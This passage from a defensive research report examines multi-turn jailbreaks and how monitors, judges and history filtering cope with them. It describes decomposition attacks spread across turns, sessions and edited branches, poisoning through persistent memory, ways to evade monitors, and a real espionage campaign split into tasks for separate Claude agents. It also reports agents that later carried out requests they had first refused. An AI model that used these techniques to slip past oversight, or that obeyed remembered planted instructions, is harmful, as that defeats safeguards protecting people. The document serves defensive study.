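A history with a valid signature can still be harmful. In a gradual jailbreak, the attacker really sent the messages and the model really wrote the answers, so the history passes every check. Integrity rules stop an attacker from skipping the early turns by inventing them, but an attacker who can get the model to cooperate in those turns doesn't need to forge anything. The system must still decide which genuine turns should influence the next answer.

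### What carries over when the model changes

Some services respond to a flagged request by switching models and keeping the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In both cases, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including memory, web search results and files.

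If a classifier flags a request in certain categories, such as offensive cybersecurity, a less capable Claude model receives the same request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and the less capable model stays selected until the user changes it. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model.

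Earlier turns still affect the checks after a switch. Anthropic warns that returning to the original model may trigger the safeguards again if the flagged request is still in the conversation, and says that editing the previous message often helps. In this report's notation, neither F nor G removes anything automatically. The user can remove the flagged request by editing it, but the turns before it remain.

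The protection comes from changing M to a less capable model, which can give less dangerous help and has its own safeguards. But this model also receives the answers that the more capable model wrote before the flag. If those answers already contain most of what the user needs, the second model may only have to supply the rest. Its safeguards therefore have to evaluate the whole conversation, including what the first model wrote.

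Applications that use the API have to set up this kind of switch themselves, and billing rules can make it cheaper to pass on the full history. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a refused request to a Claude model can come with a credit towards a retry on another model. To use the credit, the application must retry within five minutes with exactly the same instructions, messages and tools, so it would lose the credit if it removed the suspicious turns first.

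## When removing history helps and when it hides the danger

The case for history isolation rests on three premises:

- The latest request shows the danger by itself, so a judge does not need the earlier turns.
- The earlier turns are the reason the main model answers instead of refusing.
- Legitimate users can do without those turns.

An open request wrapped in a pretext can satisfy all three premises. For example, a user might tell a long story about his job and then ask outright for something the model should refuse. Isolation suits this case well because the judge can recognise the request without the story, and the story may be what leads the model to comply. But a rule that runs at every turn also has to handle conversations in which one or more of the premises are false.

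### Whether the latest request shows the danger

Some attacks contain no request that is harmful by itself. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define them formally. The user splits a harmful goal h into requests q_1 to q_k such that

q_1 ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but q_i ⊭ h for every i

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests achieve the goal only together, so a judge that receives one request at a time never receives one that it should refuse. To find the closure point, it needs a record of what the user already has.

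In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark of tasks for AI agents, a harmful goal takes 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven. A harder version inserts a harmless request into each gap between requests with a probability of one half. Seven harmful requests then spread over ten messages on average, so a judge that reads only the last three turns and the new message never receives the whole plan. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) argues mathematically that a defender may need information from arbitrarily far back, so no fixed window is always long enough.

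An earlier message can also change what an ordinary request means. *DailySafe* (2026) tests this with everyday hazards. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has said earlier that a vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. The final request, the images and the model's earlier answers are the same in both versions. The researchers built 60 such pairs and tested four recent models three times on each version. The models supported the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the earlier message made it dangerous, and in 71% to 85% when it did not.

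A judge that received only the final request and the images could not tell the two versions apart. These cases involve potential accidents rather than jailbreaks. One of the four models, Claude Opus 5.5, also classified all the answers, but the differences are far too large to be explained by a few misclassifications.

Earlier turns can also help a detector recognise a harmless user. Qiu and Li's detector flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations at some turn when it scored each message alone, but only 22.0% when it scored all the user's messages so far. Including the earlier messages also reduced the share of harmful conversations it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages imply that the test had only 82 harmless conversations, and its substitution ciphers are unlike ordinary language, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

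The result still illustrates a drawback of pretext stripping, which can only add refusals. In this test, a system that refused whenever either check flagged a conversation would have refused at least 51.2% of the harmless ones.

When the latest request is openly harmful, a judge may gain little from ignoring the history. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a safety gate that reads the main model's activations. The gate fired on 93.0% of harmful requests given alone, and on 89.5% when a harmless question on a related topic and its answer came first, so removing that exchange would recover 3.5 percentage points. But a single harmless exchange is a mild test, and a long conversation written to mislead could reduce detection much more.

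The clearest evidence of a user's purpose may come at the start of a conversation. *BioShield* (2026), which describes a firewall for language models used in biology, gives an example in which the model refuses an openly forbidden request and the user then pursues the same aim through milder questions. A judge can connect those questions to the refused request only if it sees the history, because no other message states the aim. In preliminary experiments with a history-aware scanner, 22.7% of attacks still succeeded.

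### Whether the earlier turns cause the failure

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison, removing the history stopped nearly all the attacks about illegal activities on GPT-4o Mini. But on GPT-5 it only reduced the attack success rate from 43.9% to 28.9%, and in some tests with offensive content it raised the rate.

Removing turns from the main model can at best make it as robust as it is to the latest request alone. If a is the ASR with the history and b the ASR without it, the largest possible gain is

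a − b

Isolation would stop almost all of the successful attacks on GPT-4o Mini. For GPT-5, it would lower the ASR by 15 percentage points, leaving about two thirds of the successful attacks in place. Where the history lowers the ASR, isolation would help the attacker. An operator therefore needs to know how well the main model handles single requests before deciding whether isolation is worthwhile.

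The value of b is also likely to change once attackers know about the defence. The scripts in this comparison were written for a model that reads the whole conversation. If the application drops the earlier turns, an adaptive attacker can put the whole story into the last message, which makes the attack an ordinary single-message jailbreak. But a system that also removed the justification from the latest message might get below b.

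Long conversations also give some evidence that the history itself affects safety. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all answers were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh. In longer runs, the guard model Llama Guard rated about half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe for much of the conversation after turns 30 to 40, but the assistant's answers stayed less safe than the user's messages and became worse near the end. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer answers. The researchers do not conclude that the history is the sole cause, because a message that Llama Guard rates as safe can still pursue a harmful aim by referring to something earlier in the conversation.

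Keeping only the most recent turns may not remove enough history to help. Judging by Wei and colleagues' replays, a five-turn attack would often succeed with just two earlier turns and the latest message.

Isolation also has no effect on what the attacker remembers. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested agents that started afresh in every round against an attacking model that kept their earlier answers and adjusted its approach. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of first rounds, but in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests with up to 15 rounds. Repetition could account for much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once in about 14% of contests. Either way, the agents failed without any conversation history to mislead them.

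### Whether legitimate users can do without the earlier turns

The question "And for a child?" is unclear on its own. After a question about the dose of a painkiller, it is a responsible and important question. Without the history, a model has to guess the subject or ask for it again, and a judge cannot tell whether the question is about medicine or passports.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how often people depend on earlier turns. They had four models answer the later messages in real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM, with different versions of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history. They estimated that 36.4% of the later user messages could be answered without any earlier text.

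The results depended on what was left:

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Much worse |
| The user's earlier messages, without the model's answers | Slightly worse |
| The previous turn only | Often about as good |
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | Often better |

Deleting the whole conversation history is a poor default for a general chatbot, but users may hardly notice a filter that removes less. The summaries helped partly because models tend to repeat their earlier answers when they can read them.

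Models also carry over their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues found such errors in about 14% of GPT-5.2's answers. For example, the model reused a setting from earlier code in a program where it did not belong. For 96 of these answers, the researchers replaced all the model's earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and had it answer again. None of the 96 errors recurred, so the length of the history alone does not explain them.

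These are averages over subjects such as coding, mathematics, education and creative writing, and an average can hide a rare but serious loss. A system that filters history could answer a thousand programmers well and still drop the one message in which a user mentioned an allergy. The pairs in *DailySafe* show how isolation meant to prevent deliberate harm can cause accidental harm, because a model that no longer has the vehicle's height cannot warn the driver.

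History may also be necessary to refute a claim. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) gives an example from Parloa, whose AI agents handle telephone calls. A caller tells the agent that a supervisor has already verified his identity, then asks for the full Social Security number on file. A filter for violent or abusive language would not flag this message, but the earlier conversation shows that no verification took place.

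Parloa's guard model receives the whole conversation at every turn, with labels that mark the agent's answers and system events as trusted and the caller's words as untrusted. The software neutralises any characters that a caller could use to imitate those labels. The guard can then compare a caller's claim with the trusted record. According to Luque Pérez, the guard's detection rate for attempts to switch roles was 11.6 percentage points higher with the labelled format than with a plain data format.

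In the company's own test on 1,803 conversations, the guard caught 91.2% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the legitimate callers. Its weakest category was role switching, at 88.8%, and the misses were mostly callers who claimed in ordinary language that the system had already done something. The false claim about verification is an attack of this kind, so the guard may miss it even when it has the history needed to refute it.

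Earlier refusals may also be protective, so deleting them can make attacks more likely to succeed. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.64% of those in which the model had refused the first message. The refusal may not have caused the difference, because a model may refuse at first where its safeguards are strongest. The edited conversations of Li, Zhang and colleagues make a causal effect more plausible.

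A refusal in the history does not guarantee that an agent will keep refusing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had first refused a dangerous request later carried it out. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

### Different histories for the judge and the model

The judge needs the history to assess where the conversation is going, while the main model needs only enough of it to answer the question. This favours giving the judge the full history and the model a filtered one. The table compares this design with two simpler ones. Its entries are inferred from what each component receives and are not test results.

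| Case | Full history for judge and model | No history for either | Full history for the judge, filtered history for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open forbidden request after a persuasive story | The story may mislead both | The story has no effect, but the model may still answer the bare request | The story may mislead the judge, and the model if the filter keeps it |
| Harmless requests that add up to a harmful whole | The judge can connect them | Neither can connect them | The judge can connect them |
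| "And for a child?" | The model can answer | The model has to guess or ask | The model can answer if the filter keeps the subject |
| A false claim about an earlier verification | Both can check the claim | Neither can check it | The judge can check it |
| An earlier fact that makes a plan dangerous | The model can warn the user | The model lacks the fact | The model can warn the user if the filter keeps the fact |
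| A milder request after a refusal | The refusal is available as evidence and may restrain the model | Both benefits disappear | The judge keeps the evidence, and the model may lose the restraint |

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a system in which a moderator model and the main model both see the full conversation. When the moderator finds a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message. The main model then answers based on both the warning and the earlier turns, so the warning has to outweigh the influence of those turns.

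With separate histories, the system would work as follows at each turn:

1. It stores the full history where neither the user nor the filter can change it.
2. The filter selects what the main model receives.
3. The main model writes a candidate answer from the filtered history and the new message.
4. The judge reads the full history, the new message and the candidate answer, and decides whether the user may have the answer.

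The judge has to read the candidate answer because the filter may not have removed enough. It must also compare that answer with everything the user has already received, including turns removed from the model's input. Otherwise, the model could supply the last part of a harmful answer with no sign of the other parts in its input.

### Evidence for separate histories

There is evidence for the parts of this design, but no study has directly tested the combination against gradual jailbreaks. Monitors such as TurnGate read the full history, but so does the main model. Huang and colleagues filtered the main model's history but measured the quality of ordinary answers, not the attack success rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the history during attacks but had no separate judge to read it.

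The filter could start with the model's own earlier answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the reason as an inequality for tasks that a user explains a little at a time:

P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

On average, a model is less likely to be right when it reads its earlier answers along with the user's messages, because those answers contain guesses that the user has since corrected. Leaving out the earlier answers would also deprive attacks like Crescendo of the text they build on, though the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this would not stop every such attack.

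Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether the main model should receive its earlier answers. With it, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens, so the classifier evidently kept much of the history. Its training rewarded good answers and low token use. A safety filter would also have to learn which turns make a harmful request seem acceptable.

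A closer parallel is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a separate language model that removes such instructions before the main model receives the text. The cleaning model can be small and open, such as Llama 3.1 8B, even if the main model is GPT-5. This resembles filtering a conversation's history, but it is easier in one respect because a hidden instruction does not belong in the document, whereas the turns of a gradual jailbreak are part of the conversation and may each be reasonable.

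*CausalArmor* (2026), which also concerns prompt injection, adds a monitor that triggers the cleaning when untrusted text has too much influence on the agent's next action. It also shows that removing only the attacker's words can fail, because the agent may already have written reasoning based on them. If that reasoning stays in the history, it can lead to the same harmful action. A filter against gradual jailbreaks would likewise have to remove both the manipulative message and the answers it produced.

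The judge may not need the raw transcript either. *Reflections and Fragments* considers a defender with a compressed memory of the conversation. The memory is good enough if it never gives the same state to two histories when a substantive answer could lead to harm after only one of them. The paper proves that a defender with such a memory can refuse at every risky point and still answer at the safe ones, assuming that refusing is itself safe. The theorem specifies what the memory must preserve, but building such a memory would require knowing which details will matter later.

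Some experiments support giving judges shorter inputs. In *Defensive M2S*, the best guard model trained on compressed conversations caught 93.8% of the harmful ones in its test. Parloa replaced the raw output of software tools with short notes such as "SSN verification tool called". This shortened the guard's input by about 40% and removed text that attackers could have copied to forge a tool result. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors of AI agents often did better with less material. They also cite research in which more history alone did not help monitors catch a task spread over several steps, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious developments caught it.

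The format of the judge's input matters as well as its length. When Parloa passed the conversation to its guard as a live exchange, the guard sometimes responded as the agent instead of judging it. Putting the transcript into a single message fixed this and cut unnecessary alarms from the content filter by 71%. This format may also give a judge some protection against being persuaded by the conversation it reads, but Parloa's figures do not measure that.

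Speed is another constraint. Parloa's guard runs at the same time as the main model and returns its verdict in a median of 284 milliseconds, while the main model usually takes one to three seconds, so callers rarely notice the check. But this arrangement does not suit a judge that has to check the candidate answer, because a guard that finishes before the main model cannot have read the whole answer.

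## Manipulation spread across sessions and accounts

Even a judge that reads a whole session has no access to the user's other sessions. Suppose a user wants the three harmless pieces of information from the earlier example, A, B and C, but asks for each in a separate session. No session contains more than one piece, so the judge can still let all three answers through.

The closure point for such a user depends on U, which is everything the user has received in all sessions so far:

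t* = min { t : Suff(U_(t-1), p_t, r̃_t, g) = 1 }

Here t counts the user's turns across all sessions. To determine U, a system must identify which sessions belong to the same person and keep some record of them.

### The scope each kind of manipulation requires

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort multi-turn attacks by how the attacker organises them, and use these categories to work out how much a monitor has to read. One attack can combine several categories.

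| What the attacker does | What the monitor has to read |
|---|---|
| Escalates the conversation step by step | Usually one full session |
| Revises the strategy during the attack | Usually one full session |
| Explores several branches and uses the results of some to steer others | Related branches, linked together |
| Divides the aim among isolated sessions and joins the answers outside them | Linked sessions |

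The last two rows are based on analysis. The experiments cover only the first two kinds of attack, because the researchers found no suitable implementations of the others whose parts they could test separately. The claim about divided aims is nearly true by definition, because a monitor that reads one session cannot have enough evidence if no single session contains enough. It remains an empirical question how often real users divide their aims so cleanly and how well a monitor performs once it has the linked sessions.

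### What isolation between sessions protects and removes

A new chat without memory protects the model from a persuasive story told in an earlier session, but the model also has no record of what it has already given the user.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the effect of this reset. They divided two harmful goals into steps and gave the same steps to nine models in three ways. An attempt counted as successful if the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the steps, 26% when the steps arrived in successive turns of one session, and 37.4% when each step had its own session.

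In this test, keeping the steps together helped the models refuse, whereas a persuasive history makes refusal less likely. Isolating every turn would therefore have helped the attacker. The size of the effect varied, and dividing the goal made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test also covered only two goals, too few to estimate the general risk.

A provider can extend the earlier design with separate histories by letting the judge's rule, G, select from several sessions:

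v_t = C(G(H^(1), …, H^(s)), p_t, r̃_t)

H^(1) to H^(s) are the histories of the user's linked sessions, including the current one. The main model still receives only the current session.

### Edited and abandoned branches

When a user edits an earlier message and continues from there, the conversation branches. The application normally sends the model only the path from the first message to the newest one, so the history omits answers the user has already read on abandoned branches.

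A user could ask for and receive A at turn 3, edit that request to ask for B, and edit it again to ask for C. Each path would contain only one of the three pieces. Editing a refused message also removes the refusal from the path.

According to Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, the monitor has to connect branches that share a target, an earlier history or the feedback that guides the attacker's search. If it evaluates each branch separately, it can miss the search even when it checks every branch.

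Linking branches of one conversation should be easier than linking sessions. A provider that stores the conversation can record which message replaced which, without guessing who the user is. If the client stores the history, each branch arrives as a separate request, and the provider has to link them by matching the parts they share.

The number of branches alone is weak evidence, since people also edit messages to correct mistakes or get better answers. A series of edits that each reword a refused request would be more suspicious. The adaptive attacker in the TurnGate tests could return to earlier turns in this way.

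### Persistent memory

Some assistants save information about the user and add it to later sessions. If m is the saved memory, the model's answer is

r_t = M(m, H_(t-1), p_t)

An earlier session can then influence the model even when the history is empty, because a claim or instruction can stay in m long after the conversation that introduced it has ended.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation across sessions in AI agents. In the first session, the agent received an attacker's instruction, usually through outside content such as a document. The researchers checked whether the instruction had entered the agent's memory, then removed the original text and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents followed remembered instructions from outside content in 59% to 76% of cases. On average, in about 56% of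 cases the agent followed the instruction, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, so a monitor that read only the second session would have had little to detect.

These percentages count only cases where the instruction had entered memory. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which probably made it more likely to save the instruction. Most importantly, the attacks came mainly from third parties. A user trying a gradual jailbreak might also exploit memory, for example by getting a false claim about their profession saved as fact, but the test does not measure how often that would work.

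Memory can also cause problems without an attacker. *PersistBench* (2026) tests assistants for "cross-domain leakage", where saved information affects responses about an unrelated subject, and for memories that make a model too ready to agree with the user.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as a separate security boundary, with controls on what a system writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes. As with summaries, the system could record who made each claim. Even then, memory would be a poor substitute for a monitor's record, because it is designed to make answers more useful and may leave out evidence a monitor needs.

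### Deciding what to keep from earlier sessions

The most direct way to detect an aim split across a user's requests is to compare them with each other. But an account with 1,000 requests has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, so the monitor has to either read all the requests together or select which ones to compare.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared these approaches on 26 attacks on AI agents and 28 harmless scenarios, 14 of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each session separately, the full log of all sessions, or the 50 messages that a selection program ranked highest. Another model then reworded the sessions that the first judge had flagged, making up to six attempts to get them past the judge.

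| What the judge received | Original attacks detected | Reworded attacks detected | False alarms on harmless scenarios that resembled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Linking the sessions did not help when the judge had to read everything. The full logs fitted into the model's context window, so the missed attacks were not caused by text being cut off. As with GradSafe and DeepContext, a large amount of harmless text seems to have hidden the attacks. A full log also creates a new risk, because fragments from several sessions can combine into an instruction to the judge.

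The test is small, and the judge had different instructions when it read the selected messages, which may explain part of their advantage. The rewording was also aimed only at the judge that read sessions separately. An attacker who knew how the selection worked could try to keep the important messages out of the 50.

Isak and Dressman object to selecting the most suspicious messages because the parts of a divided attack may look ordinary until they are together. Their detector, Magnet, keeps a list of what the model has produced for each user. Experts first break down known kinds of attack into components. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks the components it contains. Magnet then combines the marks:

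V = v_1 ∨ v_2 ∨ … ∨ v_s

Each v is a list of zeros and ones for one session, with one entry per component. An entry in V is 1 if any session has a 1 in that position. Magnet flags the user when V contains a fixed share of the components for any attack, so a reviewer can see which components caused the alarm. Magnet does not use the user's stated purpose, which makes a false story less useful.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, all with the same language model as the judge. Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, selecting the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Precision was about 95% for all three. Most of the improvement therefore came from linking the sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than message selection did.

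Magnet's advantage was clearer in part of a test in which the attacker repeated suspicious messages to crowd out others. With 25 copies, Magnet caught 66% of the attacks and message selection caught 43%. With 15 copies, message selection did better, catching 71% compared with Magnet's 62%. Copies should not change V, so the variation in Magnet's results probably comes from the language model that marks the components.

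Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down. The test covered two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used one account and did not adapt to the detector.

### Monitoring a sequence of subtasks

A sequential monitor reads a user's subtasks in order and judges their combined purpose each time a new one arrives. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues developed this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their dataset contains harmful tasks for AI agents, split into human-checked series of subtasks that seem harmless. Each series marks the subtask at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. A monitor gets credit for an alarm at or before that subtask, even at the first one.

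Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful and 583 harmless series from this dataset to generate full conversations with an agent. They also added a stricter measure of timing, which counts the first alarm only if it comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieves the goal. The table gives results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

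| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The combined purpose of all messages so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The user's messages and tool results so far, with a prompt from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The agent's current action, with all messages so far as context | 94.3% | 43.3% |
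| Quotations that another step extracts from the messages so far | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the sequence made the monitor much better at detecting a harmful conversation, but most first alarms still came at the wrong time, almost always too early and often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Judging the agent's action improved the timing. The timing figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. When they used separate data to choose them, the figures with Gemma as the monitor were about 12 percentage points lower on average.

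All the subtasks in this test belonged to one conversation. To use the same method across sessions, a provider would first have to link the sessions and order the subtasks. Unrelated work between subtasks would probably make detection harder, since Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that adding random harmless subtasks reduced recognition.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of divided work. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

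The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the software combined the results across sessions. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. The company then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which would stand out in an account's records even if every request looked harmless. The request rate of a person who asked one question a week would not stand out.

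The report confirms that attackers use this method outside experiments. It does not explain how Anthropic linked the accounts or how many similar operations it missed, so it offers little evidence of how well account-level monitoring works. Anthropic could also see only the group's activity on Claude.

### Privacy, shared accounts and wrong links

Linking sessions requires a provider to keep information about all users, most of whom never attempt an attack. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even the monitors that judged the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as errors because the agent did no harm. In an account-level record, though, a refused request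 may be the clearest evidence of what the user wants. Keeping it could help stop a later attempt, but it could also leave a person under suspicion because of one question.

A patient attacker can outwait a record that expires after 30 days, but a permanent record, as in Magnet's design, can accumulate marks against a harmless user for years. For example, a web developer might build a login form in one session and write code for sending email in another, both of which could count as components of an attack. A short list of marks reveals less than full transcripts, but it leaves out the context that would show why the work was innocent.

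Shared accounts make such combinations more likely. Suppose an attack has three components, and each has an independent 10% chance of appearing in a harmless person's history. The chance that all three appear is 0.1%. If ten such people share an account, the chance that a given component appears in the account's history is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the chance that all three appear is about 28%, even though perhaps none of the ten contributed more than one.

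The same calculation applies when a provider links separate accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest studying payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses as ways to catch attackers who use several accounts. However, a university can share a few IP addresses, and a family can share a payment card. A broader rule for linking accounts is harder for an attacker to avoid, but it may also group more unrelated users. A wrong link does less damage if the system checks the next answer more carefully than if it closes every linked account.

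### Users who go elsewhere

A provider can link only the activity on its own service. A user could get one piece of information from one company and a second from another, then use both to work out a third with an open-weight model running on a private computer, where no provider can monitor its use.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study a version of this problem in which the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the harmless-looking parts, and the weak model combines the answers. The benefit to the attacker is

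Δ = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. On 50 hard multiple-choice biology questions, dividing the task raised the success rate with GPT-5 from 1.3% to 50.6%, while the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

Brown and colleagues propose defences that track each user's requests and answers, which assumes that the user keeps the same account. Attackers may avoid this tracking by changing accounts. Even if an attacker uses only one account, the strong model's provider receives only separate questions, because the attacker combines the answers on their own computer. The monitor therefore has to infer the attacker's aim from the separate questions and answers.

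Providers could share records to link activity across companies, but an error at one company could then lock a harmless user out of all of them. Sharing records also would not cover open-weight models. Account-level monitoring is therefore most useful when the attacker needs something that only the monitored model can supply.

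## How the defences are tested

Developers of the defences ran most of the tests described so far, and they chose the attacks, the judge and the harmless conversations themselves. These choices can change a result as much as the defence does. A sound test settles them before anyone sees the scores:

1. State the threat model: what the attacker knows, what they can see, and whether they may use several sessions.
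2. Fix the target, which is the whole system: the main model and its version, its standing instructions, any other filters, and the text that each component receives.
3. Choose harmful goals that played no part in building the defence, and decide between stored conversations and a live attacker.
4. Set the attacker's budget of turns, retries and fresh starts.
5. Choose the judge that decides which attacks succeeded, and check it against people.
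6. Collect harmless conversations that resemble the attacks in length and subject, along with ordinary ones.
7. Choose the defence's threshold on separate data, then leave it alone.
8. Report the ASR, the false-positive rate per conversation, the turn of the first alarm, the delay and the cost.

Sheta and colleagues state their threat model unusually clearly. Their attacker may suspect that a detector is present but does not know its threshold or the gradient it uses for comparison, and they claim nothing about attackers who know either. As a baseline, they gave Llama Guard 3 only the users' messages, and its AUROC on the human-written attacks was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. As they point out, Meta designed Llama Guard to read answers too, so this is weak evidence about how well it works when used as intended.

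### The judge and the attacker's budget

*MT-JailBench* measures how much the budget and the judge can change an ASR. It first ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests, using the settings from the original papers and up to 50 exchanges with the model. It then gave every attack the same limits: ten exchanges in total, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. It also rescored the attacks, counting a success only if three model judges agreed. The table gives the ASRs on Llama-3-8B, all without any added defence.

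| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Limited budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-Door | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

Under the common conditions, Foot-in-the-Door drops from first place to fourth, and Crescendo rises from fourth to first. X-Teaming's ASR fell by 31 points only because it had fewer chances, a drop that would look like the effect of a good defence. If an attacker gets 50 exchanges with the undefended model and ten with the defended one, the results don't show how much the defence contributed. A test that stops at the first refusal has the same problem, because a real attacker would try again.

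Requiring three judges to agree gives a stricter standard, but not necessarily a more accurate one, since a single judge's oversight can turn a real success into a failure. The effect of judge errors also depends on how often attacks succeed:

measured ASR = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true ASR, s is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Suppose s = 90% and f = 5%. If the true ASR is 60%, the measured ASR is 56%, which is close to the true value. If a defence lowers the true ASR to 2%, the measured ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the measured successes are actually failures.

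People can check the apparent successes quickly, because a good defence leaves few of them. They should also read a sample of the apparent failures, especially if the judge and the monitor are the same model. An attack that this model misses in both roles would be counted as a failure even if it succeeded.

### Stored conversations and live attackers

In a stored test, researchers replay recorded conversations. Every classifier receives the same text, so anyone can repeat the test, and no classifier can do better just by facing weaker attacks. In a live test, a person or program writes each message after reading the defended system's last answer.

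Replaying recorded conversations suits a classifier that only blocks. Such a classifier changes nothing before its first block, so the recording fairly represents what would have happened up to that point. After that, a real attacker would react to the refusal, and the recording no longer applies. Replay can therefore show when the classifier would first have stopped the conversation, but not whether the attacker would eventually have succeeded.

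History isolation is harder to test with recorded conversations. If the application removes turn 1, the model may answer differently at turn 3, and the recorded message at turn 4 may refer to text that no longer exists. The attack could then fail because the conversation has stopped making sense, which a live attacker would notice and fix. Defences that ask questions or give limited answers need live tests for the same reason.

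In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of test on nine guardrails, some in two versions. The stored test used 600 queries that ActorAttack generated in advance. In the live test, X-Teaming attempted 100 harmful requests and adapted to the system's answers. The table gives some results for Llama-3-8B.

| Guardrail | ASR, stored ActorAttack | ASR, live X-Teaming |
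|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 14.8% | 95.0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 10.7% | 95.0% |
| GradientCuff | 11.8% | 64.0% |

Comparing the rows shows that GuardReasoner halved the success rate of the stored attack but did not help against the live one. With only 100 requests, the live attack's apparent increase from 91% to 95% could be chance. An operator who had seen only the stored results would have expected much better protection. The gap between the columns does not measure the effect of adaptation, because the attacks differ in other ways and X-Teaming was already far more successful without a guardrail.

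To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers could record a live attack on the undefended model and replay it against the defended one. They could then have the same attacker target the defended model directly, with the same goals and budget.

Live tests have weaknesses too. Each defence faces different messages, so researchers need several runs to separate a real difference from luck. The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Wang, Ji and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to write X-Teaming's messages, and a stronger model or a patient person might do better. A low ASR in a live test is not evidence that the defence is safe against someone who has studied its design.

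### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

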